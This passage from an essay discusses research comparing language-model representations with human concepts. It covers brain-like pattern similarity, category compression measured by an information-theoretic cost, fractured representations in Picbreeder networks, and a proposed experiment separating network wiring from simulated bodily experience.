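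The models' activity came from the words of the puzzle, which a model processes before it writes anything, so the result suggests that one-way processing can produce relationships between patterns similar to those in the brain, which has extensive feedback. But similar relationships can arise for different reasons. AAABAAAB contains two different icons, ABBACDDC four and ABCDEEDC five, so a system that only counted different icons would also place some patterns close together and others far apart. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out visual complexity, and they don't claim that models and people reason in the same way. Even models that solved few of the problems showed some match with the brain.

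### Compression and detail in categories

Human categories involve a trade-off. Putting robins and penguins together as "birds" saves effort but loses what distinguishes them. Chen Shani, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues studied this trade-off in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), using about a thousand words that psychologists had asked people to categorise in the 1970s. They scored a set of categories by

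cost = complexity + β × distortion

Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category, and β sets how much it counts. For N items in categories of sizes n(1), n(2) and so on,

complexity = log₂ N − (1/N) × [n(1) log₂ n(1) + n(2) log₂ n(2) + …]

If eight animals are divided into two categories of four, the complexity is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. If they are divided into four categories of two, it is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The smaller categories take more bits to specify but usually have less distortion.

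The groups that formed in the models' vectors matched human categories much better than chance, but they were a poor match for finer judgements, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The models' groups were also more efficient than the human ones by the study's measure. Shani and colleagues concluded that models compress information aggressively, while people keep detail that makes their categories more useful in different situations.

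The scoring favours the models because the researchers found the models' groups with a method that keeps items close to the centre of their group, which is what low distortion means. Nobody chose human categories for that purpose. The original analysis also used the vectors that a model looks up for each word before its first layer. One-way processing through the layers can't explain what these vectors lack, because they haven't gone through any layers yet. Later layers may add the missing detail when the word appears in a sentence.

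### Fractured representations

Akarsh Kumar, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that a network can produce perfect output from badly organised parts. Their main examples come from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each picture by turning the coordinates of every point into a colour.

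In one network that draws a skull, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. Kumar and colleagues used ordinary training to make a network of the same design draw the same skull. The two pictures were almost identical, but changing the new network's weights distorted the skull in meaningless ways. The researchers call the new network's representation fractured, because it builds one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, from separate pieces, and entangled, because unrelated parts change together. They suspect that large models have the same problem and that it limits how well those models generalise and create.

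If they are right, Lunt's worry about duplicated concepts has some basis. But a network that draws one picture has no new cases to generalise to, so its training does little to encourage shared parts. Training does encourage sharing in language models, and the features for "small" that work in three languages show that it sometimes happens. Anthropic's swaps of countries and other concepts often failed, though, so fracture is probably a matter of degree.

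Both skull networks are feed-forward, and one is well organised, so a feed-forward network's representation doesn't have to be fractured. The difference between the two must come from how each network got its weights.

### Separating wiring from experience

One-way processing may still cause some of the differences that appear when a model has to answer at once, as GPT-4 did with the shuffled alphabet. It could also explain why a model fails to revise a first impression, since feedback in the visual brain may help people revise theirs. Researchers could test this by showing people a puzzle briefly and then covering it with another image, which leaves less time for feedback. If people made the same mistakes as a model answering in one pass, and stopped making them when they had more time, missing feedback would be a likely cause of the model's mistakes.

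Training data seems a better explanation for the unintended rules in ConceptARC. A simple check would be to give people the same grids of numbers that the models received. If people also sorted shapes by colour number, the difference between people and models would come from the format rather than the kind of mind.

The effect of lacking a body is harder to assess. Someone who has crossed bridges knows what it is like to be cut off from the other side, and this may help them understand the metaphor of a bridge between people. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of such experiences, but it may not have learned what people rarely write down.

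To separate wiring from bodily experience, researchers could train four networks with the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation:

| | Text only | Text and acting in a simulated world |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | Network A | Network B |
| With loops | Network C | Network D |

They would then teach each network an unfamiliar concept from three examples and ask it to apply the concept in a setting unlike any in its training, without writing out its reasoning. If B and D did equally well and A and C did worse, experience would explain the gap. If C and D did better than A and B, loops would explain it. If only D succeeded, human-like abstraction would need both experience and loops. A and C, which learn only from text, would need extra text about the simulated world, because otherwise B and D might do better just because they had more information.
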